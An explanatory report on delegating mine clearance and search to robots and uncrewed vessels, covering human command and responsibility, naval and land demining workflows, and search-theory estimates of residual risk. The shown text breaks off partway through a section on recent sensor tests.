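# Sending Machines to Clear and Search: Delegation, Unknown Threats and Responsibility

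## What does a commander hand over when a machine is sent to clear or search?

Armed forces, demining organisations and rescue services use robots, drones and uncrewed vessels to look for dangers before people approach. These machines hunt mines at sea, help open routes through minefields, enter buildings ahead of soldiers and look for survivors after disasters. Clearing means finding explosive hazards in a defined area or along a defined route and removing or destroying them. Search means examining an area, a building or a stretch of water to find out what or who is there, without necessarily removing anything. A machine that does either for some time without step-by-step human direction is an autonomous unit. It returns a threat estimate, which is a statement of which dangers are present and where, ideally with a probability. That estimate is never complete, and someone has to decide whether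 other people may rely on it.

An engineer officer might give the order "find out whether this lane is safe for trucks". That order can involve at least four tasks. Someone or something has to look along the lane and judge whether each object there is a mine or a tin can. The dangerous objects then have to be neutralised, meaning destroyed or made harmless, and a person has to declare the lane safe. Read literally, the order covers only the looking and the judging, and "no, use the other road" would be a complete answer. "Safe for trucks" is also narrower than "safe", because a lane that is fit for a convoy may still be dangerous for a driver who climbs down to change a tyre.

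Military paperwork already lists some of these jobs separately. *JP 3-15*, the US armed forces' joint doctrine on obstacles and mine warfare (2016), reprints a report form with separate lines for whether a unit has reduced the obstacle, how many lanes it opened, how wide they are, how it marked them and whether a bypass exists. None of the form's 23 lines is for the chance that a mine remains in the lane, so an officer who wants to report it has to use the free-text line near the end.

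Humanitarian demining separates declaring land safe from removing explosives. Landmine Monitor's *Glossary of terms* describes land release as a sequence in which surveyors identify hazardous areas, cancel some of that land after a non-technical survey (one that relies on records and interviews), and reduce the rest by technical survey. Only ground with actual contamination is left for clearance, so some land returns to use without anyone removing anything from it. A commander who sends a robot down the truck lane has to decide whether it may only search, may also judge what it finds, or may also declare the lane safe, because permission for one of these jobs does not include permission for the next.

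### Missed threats, false alarms and residual risk

A missed threat is a danger that was present but that the searcher either did not report or reported as harmless. If the robot's sensor registers a mine but its software labels it as scrap, the truck driver is in as much danger as if the sensor had missed it. A false alarm is a harmless object reported as a possible threat. It injures nobody directly, but it stops the convoy and often brings a person forward to take a closer look, which the robot was meant to prevent.

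Reducing missed mines usually increases false alarms. If a technician sets a detector to react to fainter signals, it will normally pick up more mines but also more nails. Nobody can choose a sensible setting without knowing how serious each error would be, and that depends on who will use the lane.

Residual risk is the danger that remains after someone has declared the clearing or search complete. In mine action, the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD) defines it as the risk that remains after "all reasonable effort" to identify and remove all explosive ordnance and any suspicion of it. GICHD's *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide*, on improvised explosive devices, uses the international standards' definition of that effort, under which it is sufficient once adding more resources would be unreasonable in relation to the expected results.

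Residual risk depends on how many threats the ground held at the start, the probability of detection (the chance that a search method finds a threat present in the area it covers), and what a missed threat would do to the people who come next. It is not a count of missed mines, because nobody has that count and a lane can carry residual risk even if it contains no threats.

### Why a breach and a farm field tolerate different errors

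The United Nations Mine Action Service (UNMAS) guide *5 Pillars of Mine Action* gives the aim of military demining as "to breach minefields, not to clear them". A breach is a passage that troops make through a minefield so they can continue their advance. *Dual use security robotics*, by De Cubber, Le Flécher and colleagues, who build demining robots, makes the same distinction. Military demining has to be quick and tolerates some error, while humanitarian demining may take longer but should come close to 100% clearance.

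The demining specialist Andy Smith gives a better reason for this than a lower value placed on soldiers' lives. Under fire, a risk assessment may show that faster work is safer for the soldiers. A slow, thorough search of the lane might find one more mine, but artillery might kill more people in the meantime. Humanitarian deminers never work under fire, so they cannot justify speed this way. Smith wants them to work at whatever pace gives total confidence, and to aim for complete safety even where nobody can guarantee it. The users' needs also differ, because a convoy passes through a marked lane with a warning, while a family may plough the same field for decades.

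A practice between the two suits the truck lane rather well. *Annex 14*, a list of key terms from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), describes operators who worked to reduce the number of threat items on roads without claiming to have cleared them. By accepting a residual risk, they could improve far more road in a short time. Such work is defensible as long as nobody who later passes on the report shortens it to "clear".

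At sea, the commander receives the tolerance in advance. Under *JP 3-15* a mission against mines comes with an objective, an acceptable risk and a defined area, and there are five possible objectives:

- exploratory: establish whether there are mines at all
- reconnaissance: estimate the limits of the field and the number and types of mines
- breakthrough: open a channel in the time available
- attrition: keep the threat low while ships continue to pass
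- clearing: remove the mines from the assigned area

An uncrewed vessel completes an exploratory mission when it finds a single mine, but in a clearing mission that find is only the start. In the main text of the doctrine, the objective of clearing is to remove as many mines as possible until the risk is acceptable, while in the summary chart it is to attempt to remove all of them. A crew or machine working to the main text's objective would stop earlier.

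Building search has other difficulties. *JP 3-15* lists blocked lines of sight, dense construction and the presence of civilians among the limits on military technology in towns. A machine may report a harmless resident as a possible threat, so a false alarm can be as serious as a miss. A report that a room is empty also goes out of date within minutes, because people move.

In disaster search, the most serious miss is a living person rather than a threat. De Cubber and colleagues compare rescue robots that look for survivors with military robots that look for intruders. The technology overlaps, but a mistaken report of "nobody here" has different consequences. A rescue team that believes the report will move on and may never return, whereas a false alarm leads to some hours of needless digging. Most teams would presumably accept many false alarms to avoid one such miss, but not an unlimited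 number, because they also need that time to find other survivors.

All of these settings involve a risk to the searchers and a risk to the people who follow them. Sending a machine sharply reduces the risk to the searchers, but does not by itself make the lane safer for the trucks. It can help indirectly, because a commander with no crew in danger can more readily order a second pass if there is time.

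### Four kinds of unknown threat

An unknown threat is a danger whose presence, type or behaviour nobody foresaw when assigning the task. The phrase covers four different situations, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

- A known type in an unknown place. The robot's software can recognise a particular anti-vehicle mine, but nobody knows whether one lies in this lane. Scatterable mines, which aircraft or artillery can deliver, are a clear case: according to *JP 3-15*, even the force that lays them can record the outline of the field to within 10 metres, but not the exact position of each mine.
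- A type never seen before. De Cubber and colleagues call the incompleteness of training data a major problem for their detection software, because no dataset can hold every imaginable improvised device in every type of soil.
- An object that nobody can classify. GICHD's guide has a category for this, the "inconclusive sign": something that may or may not have to do with an improvised device but is worth recording for further investigation.
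- A danger that appears after the search. An enemy can scatter fresh mines across a lane that engineers opened an hour earlier. The robot's report was correct when it sent it, and is now false.

More thorough coverage helps find a mine of a known type in an unknown place. It helps much less with a device of an unfamiliar type, which the robot may drive past three times and classify as harmless each time. When the robot can't classify an object, the natural response is for it to refer the case to a person. Better detection can't find a device placed after the search, so the only protection is to put a time on the report, watch the lane, or search again. A reader can't tell which of these responses is needed if the threat estimate lumps all four cases together as "uncertainty".

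### Remote control, supervision and autonomous execution

The robot in the lane could work in several ways. Under remote control, a person steers it and decides each step. In supervised operation, the robot carries out the task itself while a person watches and can step in. In autonomous execution, it receives the task, carries it out and reports back, and people may be unable to intervene before it reports. Hepworth, Assaad and others at Australian institutions note in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) that armed forces still operate robots mainly by remote control.

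Real machines do not fit easily on this scale. In the opening chapter of Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*, a 2015 NATO volume, Paul Scharre argues that people use "autonomy" for three independent things: the relation between human and machine, the sophistication of the machine's decisions, and the kind of task it performs. A toaster and a mine are both simple devices that act without supervision once set, but they perform different tasks. Scharre therefore advises asking which tasks the machine does, which the person does, and how the two relate in each, rather than whether the whole machine is autonomous. The lane robot might drive itself, stop and wait for a person to judge each suspicious object, and have no means of neutralising any of them.

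The relation can also change during a mission. De Cubber and colleagues describe a team of supply robots that normally follows a central plan from a command vehicle. When the radio link fails or degrades, the robots plan among themselves until it returns. A commander who approves a supervised search with such a system has, in effect, also approved some unsupervised searching, and ought to know that when giving the order.

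### Command and control

Distinguishing command from control helps in thinking about delegation to machines. Command is the authority to decide what happens and the duty to answer for it, while control is directing how it is done, such as setting the speed, choosing the strip of ground to cover and ordering a stop. Soldiers tend to use the two terms together, and the US Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* quotes a definition that combines them as the exercise of "authority and direction" by a designated commander over forces on a mission.

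The Australian Defence Force's *ADF-P-0 Command* (2024) draws a similar distinction between command and control. As Hepworth and colleagues quote it, a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and both makes decisions and leads. Control is narrower and concerns carrying out orders. Under this distinction, the robot takes over much of the control, while the officer keeps command and hands over only the decision-making authority stated in the order.

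Much of the debate about military robots concerns meaningful human control, the requirement that people understand and direct what a machine does, and can intervene in it, enough to remain answerable. Hepworth and colleagues object that constant intervention needs a reliable link, which an enemy will try to cut, and loses the speed that made the machine attractive. They propose an alternative modelled on mission command, in which the superior states the purpose and limits, and the subordinate, here a machine, chooses how to act.

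The proposal fits a search robot in a tunnel or under water, where no link may exist, but it is weaker on what makes mission command work between people. By the proposal's own assessment, mutual trust does not carry over to machines, and shared understanding and initiative carry over only in part. It rates risk acceptance as well suited to machines, because a machine can quantify a risk and choose a course of action. That seems to confuse calculating a risk, however well, with accepting it. A robot can calculate that the lane carries a one-in-a-hundred chance of a remaining mine, but the risk acceptance that matters to the truck drivers is a recorded decision, by a person with authority, to proceed despite that figure.

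### Four senses of "responsible"

If the robot reports the lane clear, the officer opens it, and a truck hits a mine, the question "Who is responsible?" has four possible meanings.

Being responsible may mean having a duty. The engineer officer had a duty to have the lane searched properly, even before anything went wrong. People far from the site can also have such duties. GICHD's *Residual Risk Management* gives a national authority the duty to see that the risk left by explosive ordnance is at a level that authorities and stakeholders have agreed is "tolerable", although the national authority's officials may never visit the field.

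Responsibility may mean having to explain the decision to open the lane. The officer must say what the report contained, how old it was, and why the remaining risk seemed worth taking. Having to explain is not an admission of fault, and a good explanation may end the matter.

Asking who is responsible may also mean asking who deserves blame, which requires that someone fell short of what others could fairly expect of them. If the search was competent and the robot met a type of device nobody had seen before, perhaps no one fell short. Some writers call such a case a responsibility gap.

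The last meaning of responsibility is the duty to pay compensation. Depending on the law that applies, an injured driver or a farmer's family may have a claim against a state, an employer or a manufacturer even if no individual did anything wrong.

Even in ordinary operations without robots, the duty, the explaining, any blame and any debt can fall on different people. A robot does much of the looking and judging but can bear none of the four. Nobody can call it to an inquiry as they could call a sergeant, and it has no money. The officer can hand over the search of the lane, but these four responsibilities have to fall on people and institutions, or on no one.

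## How do the machines work, and which decisions do people still make?

Looking, judging, destroying and declaring are easiest to tell apart in a naval mine hunt, where each job tends to need its own equipment. Gilson lists four stages in *Remote Mine Identification from Man-Portable UUVs*, a paper on small uncrewed underwater vehicles. Detection is noticing an echo that stands out from the seabed, and classification is sorting it as mine-like or not. Identification is finding out what the object is, usually by looking at it, and the last stage is disposal or neutralisation.

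### A naval mine hunt, step by step

Suppose a navy has to open the approach to a harbour that an enemy may have mined. Planners mark the area on a chart and divide it into long, parallel strips that partly overlap. Software can work out the spacing, but a person has to tell it how wide a strip the sonar covers reliably on this kind of seabed and how much time there is. If that person overestimates the width, the vehicle will leave gaps even if it follows the plan perfectly. The planners work from charts and earlier surveys, which may be years old.

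For the sonar run, the US Navy currently uses an uncrewed boat that tows a sonar called the AN/AQS-20C. The sonar sends out sound and records what returns, and the Navy declared the boat and sonar ready for initial use together in May 2023, according to *AN/AQS-20X Minehunting Sonar and Tow Vehicle (all variants)*, an entry by DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office. NAVSEA, the US Navy command that buys ships and their systems, calls the boat semi-autonomous. Roughly speaking, the boat steers itself, while people decide where it goes and whether to call it back. They have less control over an underwater vehicle, because radio hardly travels through the sea.

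A U.S. Navy equipment list pairs the towed sonar with a helicopter that uses a laser to search for mines near the surface, so somebody has to keep track of which part of the water each sensor has covered. If the boat has finished but the helicopter hasn't flown, an area marked "searched" may have been searched at the seabed but not in the water that ships' hulls pass through.

If the boat passes a cylinder on the seabed, nobody knows about it until an analyst reviews the sonar data after the run. NAVSEA says the sonar's range and contrast data are combined into a three-dimensional image "during post-mission analysis". In the Navy's tests, both specialists and ordinary fleet sailors worked as analysts. If the boat passes the cylinder in the first hour of a six-hour run, the echo is at least five hours old before an analyst sees it, and older if other recordings are waiting.

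Navies would like to shorten that delay, and they can do so in two ways. One is to send the sonar data back while the boat is still working. Hydro International's *Demonstration Unmanned Survey in Minefield* reports that the sonar maker L-3 Klein did this off the Californian coast, and that mine-like objects were tagged at a remote station. This was a maker's demonstration, so it shows that the link can work but gives little evidence of how it would perform in a contested strait. The other way is to analyse the data on board. A 2026 Reuters article in the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald notes that uncrewed vessels now do more of this analysis themselves.

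Analyzing the recording on board saves time, but it also shifts some decisions from people to software. When analysts go through the full recording, software that marks likely mines is only an aid, and a person can still spot an echo it missed. If the vessel sends home only the pieces its software has flagged, no person will see the rest unless somebody later retrieves the recording. The software then determines what counts as a contact (the naval word for an object the searchers have picked out and logged), although the procedure may still describe the review as human.

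The analyst can dismiss the cylinder, keep it as mine-like, or ask for another pass from a different angle. Thales, a French manufacturer, says its latest sonar captures three angles in a single pass, which usually takes several passes. Dismissing the cylinder is the riskiest choice, because nobody then has a reason to look at it again. If the analyst keeps it wrongly, the result is an unnecessary trip to inspect an oil drum.

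To identify an object, a camera or a diver has to get close to it. Gilson points out that, with the underwater vehicles of the time, a ship had to enter the minefield to launch a diver or a remotely operated vehicle, so identification brought people into the minefield that the search had kept them out of. Under the procedure Reuters describes for US forces in the Gulf in 2026, crews stay outside the minefield where possible. They receive the data, identify the object and choose how to neutralise it, though navies still use divers for some tasks. Once a camera on a cable reaches the object, the picture arrives almost at once, and a person decides whether it shows a mine.

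The neutraliser may carry that camera itself. BAE Systems' Archerfish is a torpedo-shaped device about two metres long, with an explosive charge and a cable that carries video back to its operators. It destroys itself along with the mine and costs tens of thousands of dollars, so using one on a harmless object such as an oil drum is an expensive mistake. The British system described in gCaptain's *Royal Navy Deploys New Mine-Hunting Drone as 15-Nation Hormuz Coalition Takes Shape* instead uses an underwater vehicle, the Defender, to fix a charge to the mine with an attachment called Viper. The crew then sets off the charge from a safe distance. The Royal Navy put the system aboard the support ship *RFA Lyme Bay* in 2026, when Ukrainian forces were already using it. With both devices, a person steers or supervises the approach and gives the order to fire.

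An explosion proves only that the charge went off, so the crew has to send a camera or sonar past the position again. A person then compares the new picture with the old one before closing the contact. This check may take minutes if a vehicle is already nearby, or another full sonar run if it isn't. The commander ends up with a list of closed contacts, but a mine that never became a contact isn't on it, so the commander must still decide whether to declare the channel open.

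Every step in this chain involves a handover, and the handovers are a large part of why mine hunting is slow. The long-term aim is a group of uncrewed vehicles that search for, identify and destroy mines in one operation. Mark Bock, a retired US Navy captain who now works for Thales, told Reuters that this "doesn't exist today". His word deserves some weight because Thales sells mine-hunting equipment and has little reason to understate what that equipment can do.

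Navies can also clear mines without identifying each object. Uncrewed boats can tow sweeping gear that sets mines off or gathers them up. Many types of land machine work on the same principle.

### Machines that strike the ground

A flail beats the soil with chains, a tiller cuts through it with a toothed drum, and a roller presses on it. All three are meant to detonate mines or break them up. The operator chooses the route, and the tool treats all the ground along it the same way. Because these tools don't try to detect mines, they produce no false alarms, which is an advantage in soil full of scrap metal.

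Fukushima, Freese and colleagues (2008) note in *Humanitarian Demining Robot Gryphon* that mine-clearing machines cover wide areas quickly but cannot guarantee to destroy every buried mine. Deminers therefore go over the ground afterwards with hand-held detectors or dogs. The machine's own record can't show which mines it missed, because it includes only where the machine drove and perhaps how many explosions it set off.

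Manufacturers' accounts tend to leave out the second check. GCS, which makes a remotely controlled machine called the GCS-200, reports that a Croatian test centre certified its tiller for all soils and all types of anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mine. The certificate is useful because an outside body issued it, but it covers only the machine, not any particular field where someone later uses the machine.

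The Russian Uran-6, a tracked vehicle that sets off mines by pushing a heavy cylinder ahead of it, is a better-documented case of wartime use. Russia used it in Syria before taking it to Ukraine. Popular Science's *Russia's mine-clearing robot has its safety limitations* describes Russian videos from 2022 that show it on a dirt road, reportedly outside Mariupol, and on the beaches of the Azov coast. The videos are publicity, as the military analyst Samuel Bendett says in the article, but they also show an unadvertised limit. The operator has to stay within several hundred feet of the machine, safe from a mine under the cylinder but still exposed to artillery, so Russian forces used it on ground they had already secured.

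Bendett adds that human sappers, working on foot, did most of the demining. The Uran-6 protects its operator from the blast, but a person steers it throughout, so it makes hardly any of the decisions discussed here. People still do the planning and judging, and they declare the ground clear.

### Does a robot search better than a person with the same detector?

Other land machines search for mines without disturbing the ground. Most of them carry a detector that a person could also carry, so using a robot may not change the result.

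Fukushima and colleagues at the Tokyo Institute of Technology developed Gryphon, a quad bike with a long jointed arm, to search for mines. The vehicle stays on ground that deminers have already cleared and reaches into the minefield. A stereo camera maps the surface, and the arm then moves the detector close to the soil without touching it, covering two square metres in about three minutes. The robot decides only how to move the arm. An operator studies the resulting image and clicks on anything suspicious, and the robot marks the spot with paint or a plate.

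In October 2007 the team took Gryphon to a test site at Benkovac in Croatia. The site had six lanes, each one metre wide and 28 metres long, in three kinds of soil. During the trial the team did not know how many targets the lanes held, what type they were or where they were. With a Minelab F3 metal detector on its arm, Gryphon had a probability of detection that ranged from 76% in the worst lane to 93% in the best two. It produced between 0.04 and 0.11 false alarms per square metre, or about one to three per lane.

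No one swept the lanes by hand that month, so the team compared the robot's results with those of an independent test from the autumn of 2006, in which people had used the same model of detector in the same lanes with the same buried targets. The robot-mounted detector gave fewer false alarms on all three soils. It also found a larger share of the targets on two of them and a slightly smaller share on the third.

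Two things weaken this result somewhat. The tests were a year apart, so soil conditions may have differed. More seriously, Gryphon's makers reprocessed the recordings with improved algorithms after the trial and judged the images again, whereas a person sweeping by hand has to decide on the spot from a sound. The robot's recordings can be studied twice, which does seem to be an advantage, but the second reading would be more convincing if outsiders had done it without knowing the answers.

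The choice of detector could also matter a great deal. In one lane, the F3 found 93% of the targets, while another model on the same arm found 45%. Fukushima and colleagues caution that this gap may reflect the soil in that lane more than the general quality of either detector. Either way, a commander can learn little from a robot's score at one site about how it will do with another sensor in other ground.

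A more direct comparison followed in the United States, published in the optics society SPIE's conference proceedings, *Detection and Sensing of Mines, Explosive Objects, and Obscured Targets XV* (2010). Herman Herman of Carnegie Mellon University and four colleagues built a remotely controlled robot to test whether it could match a person holding the same detector. They ran one trial with the F3 and another with the AN/PSS-14, a US Army detector that combines a metal detector with ground-penetrating radar. The robot's user sat at a laptop at a safe distance, listened to the detector's tones, watched stereo video, and dragged icons for mines and harmless clutter onto a map. The team then compared the detection and false alarm rates with those from sweeping by hand. The abstract describes this design but doesn't give the scores, so this report has to rely on the figures from Croatia, despite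 their weaknesses.

In both projects, a person judged the signals, whether a robotic arm or a human hand held the detector. The trials therefore tested the robot's steadiness and the quality of its display, not whether a machine can tell a mine from a tin can.

### What has changed since those trials

Other engineers were already moving the judgement into software. *Semi Autonomous Mine Detection System* (Few, Versteeg and Herman, 2010) describes mounting the AN/PSS-14 on two small military robots and having a program interpret the readings. The person only sets the task. The program first compares each reading with the recent background to see whether it stands out. If it does, a neural network (software that learns from examples, here signals from threats at known positions) produces a confidence score for whether the source is a threat. Once the estimated position stops shifting, the robot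 marks the spot and steers round it.

The robot has four modes, ranging from fully manual driving to making all the navigation decisions itself. The operator and the robot can both change the mode, but the robot can only reduce its own autonomy. When it can't continue, it hands control back, sometimes with a question such as whether to go left or right around a blocked path. This rule is sensible, but it works only if someone is there to take over and has followed events closely enough to answer well.

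Few and colleagues concluded that the robotics posed no substantial technical barrier to fielding such systems quickly. This conclusion covers only the robotics, since detecting mines was explicitly not the focus of their project. Their own test field held anti-vehicle mines with a high metal content, which are among the easiest targets for a metal detector, although they also tested at a government site.

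Hutchison, Klager and colleagues (2010) gave the machine less freedom. Their robotic version of the Husky, a mine-detecting vehicle for road convoys, was to follow a set path and keep a chosen distance from the vehicle that controlled it. It could avoid obstacles only to protect its sensor, and only the operator could decide to leave the path. A good reason for this restriction is that a vehicle that swerves round a hole may leave the strip that the convoy will follow.

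The US Army's next machine, the Standoff Robotic Explosive Hazard Detection System (SREHD), again carried the AN/PSS-14. *SREHD Shreds the Handheld Competition* (James and Chan, 2017), an article promoting the project, traces the requirement to 2009. By 2017 the robot had passed its qualification tests at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, and the Army planned a first operational test, under realistic conditions, for 2019. Even on that schedule, the test would come about ten years after the requirement.

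SREHD can scan for explosive threats, mark them and help to destroy them. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *New Robotic System Finds and Destroys Explosive Threats*, it sprays an X on a suspected threat, and a soldier then uses the robot to lay a shaped charge there, backs the robot away and detonates the charge by remote control. Nobody digs up the object to identify it, which saves time and spares someone a dangerous job but means that soldiers will blow up some scrap metal. Hand-held metal detectors find about 200 false targets for every anti-personnel mine, according to James and Chan. A unit that laid a charge at every false alarm would soon run out, so the system depends on the radar and the soldier's reading of the display to rule out most of them.

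The robot also sprays blue dye along the trail it has cleared. A soldier who comes along later will take the dye to mean that the trail is safe to walk on, whatever the engineers intended. Donnellan (2020), writing for the national science agency CSIRO, describes an Australian design that goes further. Its demining vehicles lay a red "danger" line and then spray over it in white for "all safe", partly so that local people can see the boundary. Unless a person checks the ground before the white paint goes down, the vehicle is in effect marking it safe on its own.

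The same project's start-up partner promised a 40-fold gain in productivity, reasoning that the vehicles would work at least ten times as fast as a human deminer and for four times as long each day. The evidence did not yet support this claim, because at the time the team was still refining navigation and ground marking and had not yet developed the sensor that would find the mines.

Newer work divides the search among several robots. A NATO-funded project with Ukrainian researchers has combined three robots that together carry radar, laser scanners, a camera and a metal detector. A person can plan the mission and study the data from a distance. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reports plans to try the system on a standardised test bed. It quotes one researcher as saying that the system might "possibly in the future" survey without human supervision. Dorn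 (2019), in *Eliminating Hidden Killers*, thought a fully autonomous robot for all stages of demining might be decades away. This need not conflict with the work of Few and colleagues, because a robot that detects and avoids some mines on a test lane is a much smaller achievement than one that prepares, searches and clears a field.

### Buildings, tunnels and collapsed structures

The small drones and tracked robots that search buildings are easier to interpret than a mine detector, because almost anyone can understand a camera picture. Getting them to the right place is often harder. In *Lessons from risk assessment of countermine robotic systems*, Chappell, Moses and Aeillo (2011) divide a robot's work against explosive threats into moving to the area, investigating it and neutralising what it finds. They observed that attention tends to go to neutralising, although a mission also fails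 if the robot never arrives. They also list confined and underground places among the settings where a robot needs reliable autonomy.

Concrete and earth weaken radio signals, so a robot in a tunnel may lose its link and have to continue, wait or turn back by itself. If it continues, the commander may not see its pictures until it comes out, as with an underwater vehicle. In a building with a good link, the video is live and an operator can ask for a second look behind a door.

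When a parking garage collapsed in Lower Manhattan in April 2023, New York fire department commanders pulled firefighters out because the structure was unstable. They then sent in a four-legged robot with a camera and flew drones inside to continue the search. The machines sent back pictures, and people outside had to judge what the pictures meant. A camera can't see through rubble, so not seeing anyone is weak evidence that no one is there.

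### Who decides what

The table shows how people and the machines in this section usually divide the work. When software flags objects by itself, as in the system of Few and colleagues, the machine does some of the work that the "finds" column assigns to the person.

| Task | Who finds | Who identifies | Who destroys | Who declares the area safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval mine hunt | Sonar records and software may flag echoes; analysts choose the contacts | An operator watching video, or a diver | An operator directs the charge and gives the order to fire | The naval commander |
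| Striking the ground (flail, tiller, Uran-6) | Nobody looks first | Nobody | The tool, on a route the operator chooses | An engineer commander, or in humanitarian work the responsible authority after a second check |
| Humanitarian scanning robot (Gryphon) | The robot scans; an operator picks out suspicious spots | A deminer who uncovers the object | A deminer | The responsible authority, on the demining organisation's evidence |
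| Military route robot (SREHD) | The robot scans and marks; a soldier reads the display | Often nobody, beyond "suspected threat" | A soldier, who uses the robot to place the charge and fires it remotely | The engineer commander |
| Building or disaster search | An operator watching live or recorded pictures | The operator, or a team that goes in later | Outside the search task; specialists deal with any explosive | The commander or rescue leader, and only for as long as conditions hold |

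## How sure can anyone be that nothing was missed?

A commander usually declares a lane safe after searchers have found nothing, or have found some mines and then nothing more. Search theory helps estimate how likely the search was to detect a mine if one was there. Bayes' rule combines that estimate with the chance that the lane held a mine before the search, and gives the chance that one remains.

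### How much of the area did the search cover?

The mathematician Bernard Koopman developed search theory for military use. His paper *The Theory of Search. I. Kinematic Bases* (1956) treats separately how the searcher and target move, how the instrument behaves on a given pass, and the resulting overall chance of contact. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996), a guide for people who plan rescues, explains the mathematics more simply.

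The central quantity is the sweep width, W, the width of the strip a sensor effectively covers. A sensor that detects everything within 100 metres on either side of its track, and nothing beyond, has a sweep width of 200 metres. So does a sensor that detects half of everything within 200 metres on either side, because both sensors would find the same number of scattered targets in a single run.

Suppose a vessel wanders at random over an area A in which a mine lies somewhere, anywhere being equally likely. In a time t at speed v, the vessel travels a distance vt and sweeps an area Wvt. Now cut its track into n short pieces. Each piece has a chance of Wvt/nA of passing over the mine, and so a chance of 1 − Wvt/nA of missing it. Because the track is random, the pieces are independent, and the chance that all of them miss is the product of n such factors. As n grows, the product approaches exp(−Wvt/A),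 which gives the random search formula:

P(detection) = 1 − exp(−Wvt/A)

For example, a vessel with a sweep width of 200 metres and a speed of 2 metres per second sweeps 400 square metres every second. In 69.4 hours, it sweeps an area equal to a harbour approach of 100 square kilometres. If it moves at random, it will find on average 63% of the mines in that time, because it will cross some patches of water several times and others never. If it follows perfectly parallel lanes 200 metres apart, with a sensor that detects everything in its strip, it will find all of them in the same time. The random search would need about 208 hours to find 95% of the mines and 320 hours to find 99%.

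The random-search formula gives a rough lower limit on how well an organised search could do, and perfect lanes with a perfect sensor give the upper limit. In the U.S. Coast Guard guide, the sensor that detects half of everything in a strip twice as wide finds 75% of targets in 69.4 hours' worth of perfect lanes. A standard model of human eyesight, in which the chance of spotting an object falls with the cube of its distance, gives 79%. Rescue manuals have printed that curve for years, although the guide states that its validity as a model of vision "has never been confirmed for any situation".

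The choice of curve matters when a planner uses a target chance of detection to work out how long to search. In the harbour example, a 79% chance of detection takes about 55 hours with the perfect sensor, 69 hours with the eyesight model and 108 hours with random search. A planner who assumes a perfect sensor when the search is closer to random may stop after about half the time needed.

Vehicles also stray from their planned lanes. If the position error varies from lane to lane, some lanes overlap and others leave gaps, so coverage becomes more like that of a random search. A constant error can be worse. If the navigation system puts the vehicle's position 200 metres east of where it is, the vehicle misses a strip along one edge of the area, and repeating the plan with the same error will miss that strip again.

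### What a report of "clear" does to the odds

Bayes' rule is easiest to follow with whole numbers, so this example uses 1,000 truck lanes like the one the engineer officer has to open. Before any search, each lane has a 30% chance of holding a mine, so 300 lanes hold one each and 700 hold none. The robot's sensor finds 90% of mines. The example also assumes that somebody sorts out every false alarm, so all the empty lanes are reported clear.

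The robot finds the mine in 270 lanes and misses it in 30. It therefore reports 730 lanes as clear, and 30 of those reports, or 4.1%, are wrong. If the robot searches the 730 lanes again and the second pass is independent of the first, it misses 3 of the remaining 30 mines. The chance that a lane reported clear twice still contains a mine is then 3 in 703, or 0.4%.

Now suppose 5% of the mines are of a type the sensor cannot detect. Fifteen of the 300 mined lanes hold such a mine, and the robot will report those lanes as clear no matter how many times it searches them. It still finds 90% of the other mines on each pass.

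| Clear passes | Risk if the sensor can detect every type | Risk if it cannot detect 5% of mines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| One | 4.1% | 5.9% |
| Two | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| Three | 0.04% | 2.1% |
| Any further number | Approaches zero | Never below 2.1% |

The 2.1% comes from the 15 undetectable mines among the 715 lanes that would come back clear on every pass. Repeated passes can find mines that were missed by chance, for example because the signal was faint or the detector passed too high over a patch of ground, but not mines of a type the sensor cannot detect. After two passes, those mines account for about 84% of the remaining risk, so a third pass with the same sensor can reduce only the other 16%.

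The robot's own searches can't provide the 5% figure, since a mine that the sensor never registers leaves no trace in the data. Somebody has to estimate it from captured stocks, records, or what deminers have dug up nearby. The result is quite sensitive to this guess. An undetectable share of 1% gives a floor of 0.4%, while a share of 10% gives a floor of 4.1%, which is no better than a single pass in the original example.

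An overall test score may hide the problem too. Suppose the robot found 90% of the mines in its trial. It may have missed one in ten of every type, or all of one type and few of the others. After one clear pass, the risk is 4.1% in both cases. After two, it falls to 0.4% if the robot missed one in ten of every type, but only to 2.2% if half the misses came from a type the sensor cannot detect. The officer needs the results by type to know which figure applies.

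The starting figure of 30% matters just as much. GICHD (2011) cites a study of 15 demining programmes in which only 2% of the 292 square kilometres that deminers had physically cleared was contaminated. A share of area isn't the same as a chance per lane, but if 2% of the officer's lanes hold a mine, one clear pass with the 90% sensor leaves a risk of 0.2%. That risk is low mainly because so few of the lanes hold a mine in the first place. A robot with its detector switched off would report every lane as clear and be right about 98% of them.

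### Why a second pass tends to miss the same mines

Both columns of the table rely on the second pass being independent of the first for any mine the sensor can detect, which is often false. In *Modeling Sequential Searches with Ancillary Target Dependencies*, Wettergren and Baylog (2010) point out that the classical formulas assume independence. If each pass finds a mine with probability P, the chance of missing it n times is (1 − P)ⁿ. That formula fails when detection depends on something that stays the same between passes, such as the angle at which the mine lies. Wettergren and Baylog instead update the chance of a miss after each pass, so missing a mine on one pass can lower the expected detection rate on the next.

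Suppose a sonar finds 99% of the mines that lie at a favourable angle to its track and 54% of the rest, and four mines in five lie at a favourable angle, so it finds 90% overall. If two passes were independent, together they would miss 1% of the mines. But two passes on the same heading miss 4.2%, because the mines missed on the first pass are mostly those at a bad angle, and they are still at a bad angle on the second. Making the second pass on a different heading helps, which is a good reason for the multi-angle sonars that manufacturers now offer.

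The seabed has a similar effect. A mine among boulders is just as hard to pick out when the area is searched again. On land, soil full of scrap metal or stones can mask a mine from every robot that carries the same detector.

Software can make misses completely dependent on one another. If a program labels an echo as a rock, running it again on the same recording will give the same label and add no information. Five vehicles carrying copies of that program will make five recordings but judge them all the same way. A commander who hears that "five vehicles found nothing" may well mistake this for five independent opinions.

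### What have tests measured?

Tests from 2025 and 2026 show how far a detection rate can move when the targets, the ground or the conditions change.

The broadest recent comparison of sensors took place on test ground in Pawnee, Oklahoma, where researchers buried 150 munitions of many kinds at varied depths. The non-profit Demining Research Community runs the site with Oklahoma State University. Between June 2023 and June 2024, teams from five universities, two companies and the non-profit itself collected 34 sets of data there from hand-held, cart-mounted and airborne sensors. *A Comparative Evaluation of UAV-Based Remote Sensing and Geophysical Techniques* (2026), a preprint that has not yet gone through peer review, reports the results:

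- Ordinary colour photographs from drones showed 94.8% of the objects on the surface, though only 45.4% of targets were distinctive enough to identify uniquely.
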